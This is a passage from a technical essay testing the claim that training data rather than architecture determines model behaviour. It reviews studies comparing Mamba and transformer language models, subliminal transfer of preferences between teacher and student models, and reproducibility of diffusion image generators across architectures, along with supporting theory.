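In *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024), Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues made a similar comparison with much larger models. They trained a transformer, Mamba and its faster successor Mamba-2, each with about 8 billion weights, on the same 1.1 trillion tokens with the same hyperparameters. They also trained a transformer, a Mamba-2 and a hybrid of the two on a larger set of 3.5 trillion tokens. Of the hybrid's 56 layers, 24 are Mamba-2 layers, only 4 use attention, and the other 28 process each token separately.

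The table shows some of the scores after training on 3.5 trillion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and RULER is a set of artificial tasks that require finding or combining information in a long input, here about 4,000 tokens.

| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 75.9 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| PubMedQA (questions about medical research) | 69.2 | 75.2 | 69.8 |
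| MMLU, with five worked examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| Average of 12 standard tests | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Average of 13 RULER tasks | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

Mamba-2 was slightly better than the transformer on the standard tests and about 25 points worse on RULER. Four attention layers were enough to remove the deficit.

The MMLU result depended on how much text the models had trained on and how the researchers asked the questions. After 1.1 trillion tokens, the transformer scored 46.3% when asked to pick the letter of the right answer. Mamba scored 28.0% and Mamba-2 29.2%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The researchers then left out the list of options and compared the probabilities each model gave to the text of each answer. The gap disappeared, with the transformer scoring 39.2%, Mamba 39.3% and Mamba-2 38.2%. They conclude that the models have the same knowledge, but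 that the state-space models need more training to connect an answer with its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, Mamba-2 had nearly caught up in the letter format, which fits Betker's claim that models converge with enough training.

But models with nearly equal average scores may have answered different questions correctly. With scores of 39.2% and 39.3%, the transformer and Mamba could have been right on almost the same questions, or one could have been right and the other wrong on as many as 78% of the test questions. In the letter format, their accuracies differ enough that one must have been right and the other wrong on at least 18%. Waleffe and colleagues compared average scores rather than answers to individual questions, so their results can't narrow these ranges.

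Even with more training, Mamba-2 did much worse than the transformer on a test of exact recall. Each model read a list of made-up names and phone numbers, then had to give one person's number. The transformer was almost always right on lists of up to about 4,000 tokens, the longest input it had trained on. Mamba and Mamba-2 models trained on 1.1 trillion tokens began to fail on lists of around 500 tokens, and a Mamba-2 model trained on 3.5 trillion still couldn't answer reliably beyond 1,000. The hybrid made no mistakes on lists of up to about 5,500 tokens.

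The state-space models' wrong answers usually had several of the right digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory." On a RULER task that requires tracing variables through a long text, the transformer scored 7% at 16,000 tokens after additional training on longer inputs, while the hybrid scored 83%. The transformer tended to copy the answer from the worked example in the prompt instead of solving the new problem.

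### Why copying separates the designs

A state-space model can't copy arbitrarily long text because it has to store the text in a state of fixed size. Suppose the state has 10 bits, and therefore 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible values. If the model always picks the most probable token, everything it writes after reading a string depends only on the state's value, so it can produce at most 1,024 different outputs. The state could in principle distinguish all 26² = 676 two-letter strings. But there are 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings, and the model can copy at most 1,024 of them (5.8%) correctly, whatever data it was trained on.

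Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove the general version. If a model's state has $|S|$ possible values, and a string consists of $L$ tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of $D$, then

$$\Pr(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{|S|}{D^{L}}.$$

The state needs about $L\log_2 D$ bits to retain the whole text, so it has to grow in proportion to the text's length. The same limit applies to LSTMs.

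A transformer avoids this limit because it keeps information about every token in its input, so its working memory grows with the text. It can copy a string by finding where the last few tokens it wrote appear in the original, then writing the token that follows them there. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can do this with a size that grows only with the logarithm of the string's length.

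This method fails if the same sequence appears twice with different text after it. The researchers trained a transformer to copy random letters and then planted repeated sequences in the test strings. Its accuracy began to drop when the repeats reached five letters, which suggests that it had learned something close to the method in the proof.

Transformers also learned faster, needing about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. In another experiment, transformers, Mamba and an LSTM all learned to copy strings of up to 50 letters perfectly. On longer strings, the accuracy of Mamba and the LSTM dropped to zero almost immediately, while that of the transformers declined more gradually. One transformer remained almost perfect up to 1,000 letters, but it used a position encoding that the researchers had designed for their proof, so the choice of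 encoding evidently matters even among transformers.

The researchers then compared Mamba with Pythia transformers. All the models had been trained on The Pile and split text into tokens in the same way. Mamba was usually slightly better at predicting text than a Pythia model of the same size. But when the models had to look up numbers in phone books with at least 70 entries, a transformer with 410 million weights was more accurate than a Mamba with 2.8 billion. Models with similar loss on the same data can therefore behave very differently. Mamba's weakness probably has little effect on its average loss because ordinary text rarely requires exact recall of arbitrary details.

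The weakness also affects more natural tasks. The largest Mamba and a transformer of the same size were about equally accurate when answering questions on short paragraphs, but Mamba's accuracy fell faster as the paragraphs got longer.

### Failures before the memory is full

The limit on copying doesn't explain why Mamba-2 fails on a phone book of 1,000 tokens. Jelassi and colleagues point out that a state of only 1,000 numbers, at 32 bits each, could hold about 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, since each token takes about 15.6 bits. The 8-billion-weight Mamba-2 has a far larger state, with about a million numbers in each of 56 layers. Even at 16 bits per number, that is enough for roughly 50 million tokens from its vocabulary of 256,000. The model can't use all this space perfectly, because each new token changes what is already stored, but the phone book needs only a tiny fraction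 of it.

In *Beyond State Capacity*, Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) studied the failure by naming the person before showing the phone book. The same Mamba-2 then had to remember only one number, but it still did poorly on long lists. When the researchers put the word "target" in front of the right entry, its accuracy on those lists more than doubled.

They traced the problem to the model's gates, which control how strongly each token changes the state. Each layer calculates a token's gate from its current representation of that token. Without the added word, nearly ten layers pass before this representation clearly shows that the entry is the relevant one, and the gates respond several layers after that. By then, some of the layers that should have stored the number have already processed it.

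To test this explanation, Yarden and colleagues took the gate values for about ten tokens from a run with the added word and inserted them into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the run with the word. Increasing the gates for the right number made accuracy nearly perfect. So the architecture can do the task, but training on 3.5 trillion tokens didn't set the gates to do it reliably.

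Tong, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Importance of Gating*, show how gates can also steer what a model learns. They analyzed a simplified version of Mamba on a task with $P$ items, each with a usual label. The input shows the opposite label with probability $\epsilon$, and the model has to report whichever label it shows. The model can memorize the usual labels and be right most of the time, or it can read the label from the input and always be right. At the start of training, the speed at which it learns to read, divided by the speed at which it learns to memorize, is

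$$\frac{P\alpha^2}{(1-2\epsilon)(1+\alpha)^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of an item's signal that remains in the state when the question arrives. With 100 items and 10% of labels reversed, a model with $\alpha = 0.5$ learns to read about 14 times as fast as it learns to memorize. With $\alpha = 0.05$, it learns to memorize about 3.5 times as fast as it learns to read.

The data are the same in both cases, and only reading solves the task perfectly. The model with the small $\alpha$ eventually learns to read, but the time this takes can grow exponentially with the distance between the item and the question. Betker's claim requires enough training time, which may therefore be impossible to provide in practice. Tong and colleagues also adjusted the gates of pretrained Mamba models before finetuning them to choose among software tools described in the input. The adjustment could raise or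 lower how often the models made things up.

The training data may still influence what a state-space model forgets. In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to reconstruct a text from Mamba's state alone. With a small Mamba, the overlap between the original and the reconstruction was 98.6 out of 100 for texts of 4 tokens and 66.6 for texts of 256. In news articles, the reconstructions left out 51% of numbers for this model and 23% for a larger one. Reconstructions were also worse for names of organizations and for tweets in African American English.

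The kinds of words that Mamba tended to lose were rarer in its training text. This suggests that the fixed-size state forces the model to lose some information and the training data help determine which information it loses. However, some of the errors may come from the second network rather than from Mamba, and Hossain and colleagues didn't test the explanation by changing the training text.

Transformers and Mamba behave more alike when the information is in their weights rather than in the prompt. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested both on a puzzle in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. Given the end of a path, the model has to list the points that lead to it from the center. In earlier work, both failed at this when the prompt listed the connections. After being trained instead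 to memorize the connections of one large map, both found paths they had never seen in full. Both also developed internal representations that reflected distances on the map, although memorizing the connections didn't require this.

### A preference hidden in numbers

Two models can learn different things from the same data even if they share an architecture. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026, is an example. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told one model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They removed answers containing anything but numbers and separators, leaving 10,000. They then finetuned a second model, the student, on these answers without mentioning animals. When asked for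 its favorite animal, the student often named the teacher's.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, report that Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between models with independent starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason why shared starting weights should matter. In simplified form, suppose that a small change $\Delta$ to a model's weights turns it into the teacher. Let the matrix $J$ describe how the model's outputs on the number prompts respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the original model's by about $J\Delta$. If the student starts as a copy of the original model, one training step toward the teacher's outputs changes its weights in the direction $J^{T}J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

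$$\Delta^{T}(J^{T}J\Delta) = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student's step therefore cannot point away from the change that gave the teacher its preference, even though the training data contain only numbers. The argument does not guarantee this for a student with different starting weights, because that student has a different $J$.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, think the signal depends on accidental connections in the weights rather than on meaningful links, such as the one between cats and nine lives. They added the same random noise to the weights of both teacher and student. If the signal depended on meaningful links, the noise should have weakened the transfer, but the transfer became 1.9 times as strong in one model and 1.3 times as strong in another.

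A teacher and student do not strictly need to share starting weights for the teacher's preference to transfer. Tang and colleagues tested many pairs of teacher and student, training each student on lists of numbers written by its teacher and then measuring the probability that the student gave to the teacher's favorite animal. They counted a run as clear transfer if this probability was higher than in every control run, where the numbers came from a teacher without the preference. Pythia and OLMo are both transformers, but their designs differ.

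| Teacher and student | Runs with clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of pretraining text | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 points |

Transfer occurred in every condition but was far stronger when the student and teacher began as the same model. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the dataset alone determines a model's behavior. The Pythia models in the first four rows were all pretrained on the same text, so counting pretraining as part of the dataset doesn't explain the difference. What a student learned from the numbers depended on its starting weights and on the order in which it had read its pretraining text.

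The starting point mattered less when the training data expressed the teacher's preferences more directly. In a second experiment, Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, including the names of animals. Preferences again passed between different models, and pairs that began as the same model had no consistent advantage.

The finetuning method also matters. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, whose number depends on the rank. With a teacher that had a preference for wolves, the student mentioned wolves in 1% of its answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 22% at rank 256, compared with 9% before finetuning. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal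 Learning*, likewise found that it is typically absent with full finetuning, although Tang and colleagues did produce it with full finetuning in a small Pythia model. Rank is a hyperparameter and made a large difference here, although Betker's post dismissed hyperparameters along with architecture.

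## Image generators given the same data and the same noise

Betker claims that large convolutional and transformer diffusion models produce the same images. The most direct test is to start one of each from the same noise and compare their images.

To train a diffusion model, engineers add random noise to photographs, and the network learns to guess the original from the noisy version. The noise ranges from a faint grain to so much that the photograph disappears. To generate a new image, a program called a sampler starts with pure noise. The network guesses what clean image lies behind it, and the sampler moves a little way toward that guess. They repeat this until no noise is left. In a common version, a step from noise level $\sigma$ to a lower level $\sigma'$ replaces the current image $x$ with

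$$x' = \frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\,x + \left(1-\frac{\sigma'}{\sigma}\right) D(x;\sigma)$$

where $D(x;\sigma)$ is the network's guess. A step from 10 to 8 keeps 80% of the current image and mixes in 20% of the guess. The early steps mostly settle the broad layout, and the later ones add detail.

Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so one model can turn the same starting noise into many different pictures. With a deterministic sampler, which adds no noise, the finished picture depends only on the starting noise, the network and the sampler's settings. Two networks that always make the same predictions will therefore produce the same picture from the same starting noise and settings.

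### Convolutional and transformer models on CIFAR-10

The fullest comparison is in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), whose results first appeared in 2023. The main test used seven models trained on CIFAR-10. Six were U-Nets, convolutional networks that shrink an image in stages and then enlarge it again. The seventh was a transformer called U-ViT. The models also differed in their training procedures and samplers, and two generated an image in a single step.

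The researchers gave all the models the same 10,000 starting noises. For each noise, a separate network designed to detect copied images scored the similarity of two models' pictures, with 1 as the maximum. The reproducibility score is the share of noises for which this similarity exceeds 0.6. The least similar pair of models scored 0.7, so the two produced near-copies of each other's pictures from about 7,000 of the noises. The researchers also measured the share of noises for which two models' pictures differed by less than 15 per pixel on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. The lowest share was 0.68.

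A wider comparison covered 20 combinations of architecture, training procedure and sampler, including a second transformer, DiT. Every pair scored above 0.6. This strongly supports Betker's claim, at least for the tiny pictures in CIFAR-10.

The generators don't always produce the same image from the same noise. For the least similar pair of models in the main test, about 30% of the noise inputs produced images that weren't near-copies. Similar architectures tended to agree more, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that differences in architecture and optimization cause some of the remaining disagreement.

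It is hard to say how much of the disagreement comes from architecture without a seed baseline, meaning a comparison of models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. In the closest experiment in the study, the researchers trained a U-Net on 50,000 images generated by another U-Net of the same design, and the two models scored 0.80. Two reruns on CIFAR-10 itself might agree more than that, since they would share their training images. At least some of the U-Nets also contain attention layers, which makes the contrast between the designs less clean.

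### Small datasets and large ones

Agreement also depends on the size of the dataset. Zhang and colleagues trained U-Nets of several sizes on subsets of CIFAR-10, giving the models in each comparison the same subset. When the network was large and the subset small, the models memorized their training images, and different models produced the same copy from the same noise. When the subset was large enough, the models generalized, producing new images, and still agreed with one another. Agreement dropped between these two regimes.

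Models that memorize their training data unsurprisingly agree, since they copy the same few images. Agreement on new images is more interesting because the picture both models generate isn't in the training set.

Image generators can produce nearly the same image from the same noise even when they were trained on different images. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) trained pairs of U-Nets with the same design on separate sets of celebrity photographs, after removing near-duplicates. With up to 100 photographs each, the two networks reproduced their own training images, so the same noise gave two different faces. With 1,000 each, the faces resembled training images but were distorted in places. With 100,000 each, the networks produced nearly identical faces that didn't resemble any in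 either training set.

The researchers got similar results with photographs of bedrooms and with a simpler convolutional design. Agreement wasn't perfect even with 100,000 images. Starting from one noise sample, the two networks followed the same path for about half of the steps, then produced different faces.

That experiment changed only the photographs. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, also changed the architecture. They split a collection of face images into two sets of 30,000 and trained a U-Net and a DiT transformer on each. Given the same noise, all four models generated similar faces, which were closer to one another than to the nearest training image. The result also held for CIFAR-10 and for photographs of churches and bedrooms.

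In further tests with 300 to 30,000 face photographs, the models largely copied their training images when trained on 1,000 or fewer, and stopped at about 3,000. Beyond that point, agreement between models trained on the two halves of the data grew with the size of the dataset. The transformers agreed with each other more than the U-Nets did at every size. *Galaxy Imaging with Generative Models* (2025) found the same growth in agreement between models trained on independent sets of galaxy images.

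Wang and colleagues also trained models on two sets of photographs that differed systematically. They sorted faces by one of the main ways their pixels vary and trained models on opposite ends of the range. These models agreed much less than models trained on random halves, whether they were U-Nets or transformers. This is good evidence that the statistics of the dataset matter, because the architecture and the starting noise stayed the same.

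With too little data, even small changes in architecture can have large effects. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) trained five versions of a U-Net on the same 1,000 celebrity photographs and started them from the same noise. Some differed in their number of pooling layers, which shrink the image so that each output pixel can depend on a larger area.

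| Version of the U-Net | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Standard, with three pooling layers | Fairly realistic new faces |
| Four pooling layers | Mostly copies of training images |
| Two pooling layers | Badly distorted faces |
| Fewer channels (a narrower network) | Blurred faces |
| Circular padding | Facial features in the wrong places |

Levine and Weiss conclude that the data alone can't explain which images a diffusion model generates. Their result is compatible with the agreement on larger datasets, because the pairs of models that Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained were also between memorizing and generalizing at 1,000 faces. Some of the differences in the table might therefore disappear if the models were trained on 100,000 photographs.

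More training data probably wouldn't remove the effect of circular padding. Circular padding makes the network treat the left edge of the image as if it were next to the right edge, and the top as if it were next to the bottom, so the network has almost no information about position in the image. If one noise leads to a centered face, shifting that noise sideways will tend to shift the face too, however many centered faces the network was trained on. Betker's condition that a model be large enough doesn't exclude such a network, so the claim also needs the condition that the architecture can represent what the data contain.

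Kadkhodaie and colleagues found another limit by scrambling the pixels of 100,000 face photographs, using the same rearrangement for each. The scrambling removed no information, since anyone who knew the rearrangement could undo it, but it made a convolutional network much worse at removing noise. The network's design favors patterns among neighboring pixels, which the scrambling had separated. The agreement between image generators therefore depends partly on whether the data suit their designs.

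### Generators that don't agree

Two older kinds of generator also turn random numbers into images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator against a second network that tries to distinguish its images from real ones. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress images into short codes and rebuild them, and it generates new images from random codes. Zhang and colleagues compared a pair of GANs trained on CIFAR-10 and a pair of VAEs trained on handwritten digits. Neither pair agreed nearly as closely as the diffusion models did.

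Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that GANs and VAEs don't fully capture the distribution of the data, but it could happen even if they did. Wang and colleagues point out that nothing determines which random code should go with which picture. One GAN might use the first number in its code to turn a face left or right, while another uses the second number. Both could produce the same faces equally often and still produce different faces from the same code. In a diffusion model, by contrast, the data and the way noise is added determine the ideal path from each noise sample to its image.

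GANs and diffusion models trained on the same dataset can also produce different ranges of images. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) compared a diffusion model with a leading GAN on ImageNet. Individual images were of similar quality, but the diffusion model covered more of the variety in the data. Its samples included single flamingos, close-ups of ostrich heads and a tench without a person holding it, none of which appeared in the GAN's samples.

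### Class labels, prompts and larger models

Useful image generators usually take instructions as well as noise. Zhang and colleagues trained two U-Nets and a transformer on CIFAR-10 images and their category labels, so that a user could ask for a plane or a dog. Given the same noise and the same category, the three models produced similar images.

Models with and without labels also agreed when the labeled model was given the category that the unlabeled model had produced. To measure this, the researchers used the labeled model to generate a picture for each of the ten categories and kept the one closest to the unlabeled model's picture. Each noise sample therefore had ten chances to match, so these scores aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

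They also found agreement on ImageNet, but this is weaker support for Betker's claim because none of the five models was a transformer and the similarity threshold was lower. They reduced it from the 0.6 used for CIFAR-10 to 0.4 because ImageNet images are more complex. Earlier work had found that images with a similarity above 0.4 already look very similar, but agreement is still easier to reach at 0.4 than at 0.6.

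The results were weaker for Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that generates images from written prompts. Zhang and colleagues gave four successive versions the same prompt, for an astronaut riding a horse, and the same 1,000 noises. Versions 1.3 and 1.4, which both continued training from version 1.2 on the same images, scored 0.63 when compared with each other, again with the lower threshold. Scores among versions 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, which used different subsets of one huge collection, were below 0.21.

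All four versions share an architecture, and each later one started from the weights of an earlier one, so 0.63 is low for such closely related models. Some pictures from versions 1.3 and 1.4 were mirror images of each other, perhaps because training had included randomly flipped photographs. With the same prompt but different noise, the scores were close to zero, so the models need the same noise, not just the same prompt, to produce this kind of agreement.

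In *The Silent Assistant*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared different architectures at this scale by giving Stable Diffusion (a U-Net) and PixArt-α (a transformer) the same noise and an empty prompt. The examples they show are similar in subject and color, but they don't report a similarity score, so it isn't clear how often this occurs.

These two systems also learned from different collections of images, so an identical dataset can't explain their resemblance. The researchers attribute it to training that never completely hides the original photograph. Even at Stable Diffusion's highest noise level, about 7% of the photograph's signal remains, so models may learn to look for hints of an image when given pure noise.

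Zhang and colleagues also found that models trained on CIFAR-10 generated very similar images to models trained on CIFAR-100 when given the same noise, although the two datasets share no images and have different categories. Some of the resemblance between architectures may therefore come from features that most image collections share, such as how colors vary across a picture, rather than from the particular dataset.

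### Filling in a missing part

Models with different architectures agree less when they have to complete a damaged picture, a task called inpainting. Zhang and colleagues covered the middle of CIFAR-10 images and used models from their earlier comparison to fill in the gap. After each step, the sampler adjusted the picture to fit the visible part. The researchers removed all randomness from this procedure, so the results again depended only on the starting noise and the model.

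The U-Nets still agreed with one another, as did the two transformers, but agreement between a U-Net and a transformer dropped noticeably. The size of the drop depended on the picture. For one partly covered image, all the scores between the two types stayed above 0.5, while for another they fell below 0.3. Agreement fell further when the researchers covered 61% of the picture instead of 25%.

One of their two conjectures concerns the adjustment that fits the picture to its visible part. Calculating it requires working out how the network's guess would change if its input changed slightly. Two networks can make almost the same guesses and still respond differently to small changes. For example, the functions $x$ and $x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$ never differ by more than 0.01, but the slope of the first is always 1 while the slope of the second varies between −9 and 11. Ordinary generation uses only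 the guesses, so it wouldn't reveal this difference.

The other conjecture is that the adjusted pictures are unlike the noisy photographs the networks saw in training. If so, the training data might determine what a network does with familiar inputs, while the architecture has more influence on unfamiliar ones. Zhang and colleagues didn't test either explanation. One test would be to repeat the experiment with an inpainting method that doesn't use these slopes. If the first conjecture is right, the two types of network should then agree again.

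In either case, this is a serious exception to Betker's claim. The models were trained on the same data and produced matching images when generating from scratch, but architecture made a clear difference on a different task.

### Diffusion and autoregression

Betker's claim that autoregressive sampling gives the same images as diffusion is harder to test, because autoregressive models have no starting noise to share with diffusion models. They are hard to compare even when their random choices are removed. *Reproducible by Seed?* (Conde, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested an autoregressive model that always chose the most probable next piece, generating each picture once alone and once in a batch with others. The two versions averaged only 0.23 on a similarity scale where identical pictures score 1. Processors add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding.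 A tiny rounding difference can change one piece, and every later piece then builds on that change.

The diffusion models were all less sensitive to this. One didn't change at all in two of its three number formats, but the third lowered its similarity to 0.68, so even a comparison of diffusion models should use the same hardware, batches and number format throughout.

Researchers therefore have to look at whole collections of pictures to compare diffusion with autoregression. *Diverse capability and scaling of diffusion and auto-regressive models* (2024) did this with puzzles made of rows of panels that follow an abstract rule. The diffusion models' puzzles overlapped with the training set about as much as with a control set the models had never seen, so the models weren't relying on memorized examples. The autoregressive model, a medium-sized GPT-2, copied 4.1% of its complete puzzles and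 14.9% of its rows from the training set. It also followed the rules less consistently than the diffusion models did.

The two methods gave different results on these puzzles, but puzzles are a narrow test, and the outcome might be different with photographs or a larger model. The models also differed in more than their training task, so the study can't show whether autoregression itself caused the difference.

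Two collections of photographs can also differ even when their averages are similar. In the galaxy study, cutting the training set from 100,000 images to 1,000 hardly changed the statistics of galaxy shapes, even though the generated galaxies became much more like the training images.

*Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a more sensitive test, which used classifiers trained to tell which of two diffusion models had generated an image. One pair, DiT and U-ViT, were both transformers trained on ImageNet, and they scored similarly on a standard measure of image quality. People did little better than chance at telling which of them had made an image, but the classifiers were right 86% to 99.7% of the time. When the two models were a small and a large version of the same design, the classifiers were right only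 57% to 75% of the time.

DiT and U-ViT also differed in training and sampling, so the classifiers may have been detecting more than architecture. They separated these two diffusion transformers easily, so classifiers could probably also tell a diffusion model's pictures from those of an autoregressive model trained on the same photographs, even if the pictures looked the same to people.

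## Theories of why shared data makes networks agree, and where they stop

The simplest theoretical reason to expect agreement comes from the training objective. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, where the loss on an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. Suppose people label a certain kind of blurry photograph "dog" 70% of the time and "wolf" 30% of the time. On these photographs, a model that gives "dog" a probability of $q$ has an average loss of

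$$-0.7\log q-0.3\log(1-q).$$

The loss is 0.69 at $q=0.5$ and 0.76 at $q=0.9$. It is lowest, at 0.61, when $q$ equals the true share of 0.7. More generally, if $p$ stands for the true probabilities of the labels and $q$ for the model's, the average loss over all inputs $x$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[H(p(\cdot|x))+\mathrm{KL}(p(\cdot|x)\,\|\,q(\cdot|x))\big].$$

Here $H$ is the uncertainty in the labels, which no model can reduce. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones and is zero only when they match. A model with the lowest possible loss therefore gives the true probabilities, whatever its architecture.

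Two such models would both call every blurry photograph of this kind a dog, so they would be wrong on the same 30%.

Models that only come close to the minimum must also resemble each other. By Pinsker's inequality, if a model's loss is $\epsilon$ above the minimum, its probability for any answer differs from the true probability by at most $\sqrt{\epsilon/2}$ on average. If two models are each 0.01 above the minimum, their probabilities for any answer therefore differ by at most 0.14 on average.

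But that average can hide large differences on rare inputs. If one token in a million requires looking up a phone number, giving the right digit a probability of 0.001 instead of nearly 1 raises a model's average loss by only 0.000007. This is how Mamba can predict text as well as a transformer and still fail to look up numbers in a phone book.

This is probably the best argument for Betker's claim. It requires enough weights to represent the true probabilities and enough training to find them, both of which Betker states as conditions, but it also requires unlimited data. In a real training set, most photographs appear once, with one label. A model can bring its training loss arbitrarily close to zero by giving each recorded label a probability close to 1. Infinitely many functions do this, and they can disagree about any photograph outside the training set. Even unlimited data wouldn't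 determine what a model does with inputs that the training distribution never produces, because those inputs contribute nothing to the loss.

### Two rules that fit equally well

A small example shows how much training data can leave undetermined. A classifier tells two kinds of fruit apart by shape, $x_1$, and color, $x_2$, each either −1 or +1. In the training data, shape, color and label always match. The model computes a score, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and converts it into a probability of the label +1, $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. Because the two features are always equal in training, the loss depends only on $w_1+w_2$.

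| Weight on shape | Weight on color | Training loss | Probability of +1 if shape is +1 and color is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.018 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.018 | 50% |
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 2% |

A million more fruits of the same kind wouldn't favor any of these rules over the others, so the preference has to come from the learner. If both weights start at zero, the usual training method changes them equally and arrives at the rule in the middle row.

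Now suppose a network's earlier layers triple the color signal. The weight on color grows three times as fast as the weight on shape and acts on a signal three times as strong, so color contributes nine times as much to the score. When the score for a training fruit reaches 4, color supplies 3.6 of it and shape 0.4. A fruit with shape +1 and color −1 then scores 0.4 − 3.6 = −3.2, and the network gives it a 4% probability of being +1. A network that tripled the shape signal instead would give 96%.

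These two networks agree on every test fruit from the training distribution but give opposite answers on fruit whose features don't match in the usual way. Two different architectures that both amplified color would also agree on those fruit, but only because they share a bias.

A few counterexamples can break the tie, but only weakly. If one training fruit in a thousand is mismatched and its label follows its shape, the color-only rule has a loss of 0.022, while the shape-only rule's loss stays at 0.018. The shape-only rule now fits the data better, but how quickly a network moves toward it depends on the learner.

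### Simple statistics first

One bias that many architectures seem to share is a tendency to learn simple statistics before complicated ones. The first training step of a very simple classifier shows why this might happen. Take a linear model that separates two equally common categories, with all its weights at zero. It gives each category a probability of one half, and its first adjustment to the weights is proportional to

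$$\mu_1-\mu_0,$$

the difference between the average inputs of the two categories. Nothing else about the data affects this step. The next step also depends on covariances, which describe how much each pixel varies and how pairs of pixels vary together. Deeper networks can go on to learn patterns that involve many pixels at once.

*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2023) reported this order in a range of convolutional networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) tested networks on artificial inputs that matched the real data only in simple statistics. The networks did well on these inputs early in training and lost the ability later. In text, the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences correspond to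 means and covariances, so the theory fits the finding that transformers, Mamba and RWKV learned word frequencies before longer n-grams.

If this theory is right, networks with different designs should be most similar early in training, when they depend on the same few statistics. The similarity should extend to networks trained on different samples from one population, because those samples have nearly the same averages and covariances. But the theory describes the order of learning and predicts little about the fully trained networks. It also doesn't resolve the fruit example, because the averages of the two categories differ as much in shape as in color.

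### The best denoiser only copies

Diffusion models allow a sharper analysis, because the best possible network for a finite training set has a known formula. A diffusion model trains to minimize the squared difference between its guess and the original image. Let $y_1,\dots,y_N$ be the training images and $x$ an image with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The best guess is a weighted average of the training images:

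$$D^*(x;\sigma)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j}e^{-\lVert x-y_j\rVert^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

The weight $w_i$ is the probability that the noisy image came from training image $i$. For example, suppose the training set has two one-pixel images, with brightness 0 and 10, and the noisy pixel has brightness 4. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10, either image could easily have produced the noisy pixel, and the best guess is 4.75. If the standard deviation is 1, the darker image is overwhelmingly more likely, and the best guess is almost exactly 0.

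The sampler lowers the noise step by step, so it ends up at a training image. Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, describe this as positive feedback, in which moving toward a training image raises that image's weight and strengthens the next step toward it. A network that fully minimized its training loss could therefore only reproduce its training images, so a diffusion model that produces a new image must depart from that optimum.

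Two networks trained on separate sets of faces generate the same new faces if they have enough photographs, even though each network's optimum is to copy its own training faces. This is a problem for the argument that networks agree because they all approach the same optimum. The two optima would coincide with unlimited images, but Kamb and Ganguli point out that the formula would need a number of images exponential in the number of pixels to come close to that point. So the networks must depart from their optima in similar ways.

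In *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025) compared four networks trained on CIFAR-10, two U-Nets and two transformers, with the formula at 150 noise levels. The networks came close to the formula at very low and very high noise levels, but their errors were large at levels between 0.3 and 10. In the examples from the middle of this range, the networks made visibly similar errors despite large differences in architecture and training settings.

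### Does locality come from the design or the data?

Kamb and Ganguli derive the departure from two properties of convolutional networks. One is locality, meaning the guess for each pixel depends only on a patch of the image around it. The other is equivariance, meaning the network applies the same rule at every position. They find that the best possible denoiser with both properties has the same form as the copying formula, but compares the patch around each pixel with every patch in the training set and averages the central pixels of those patches.

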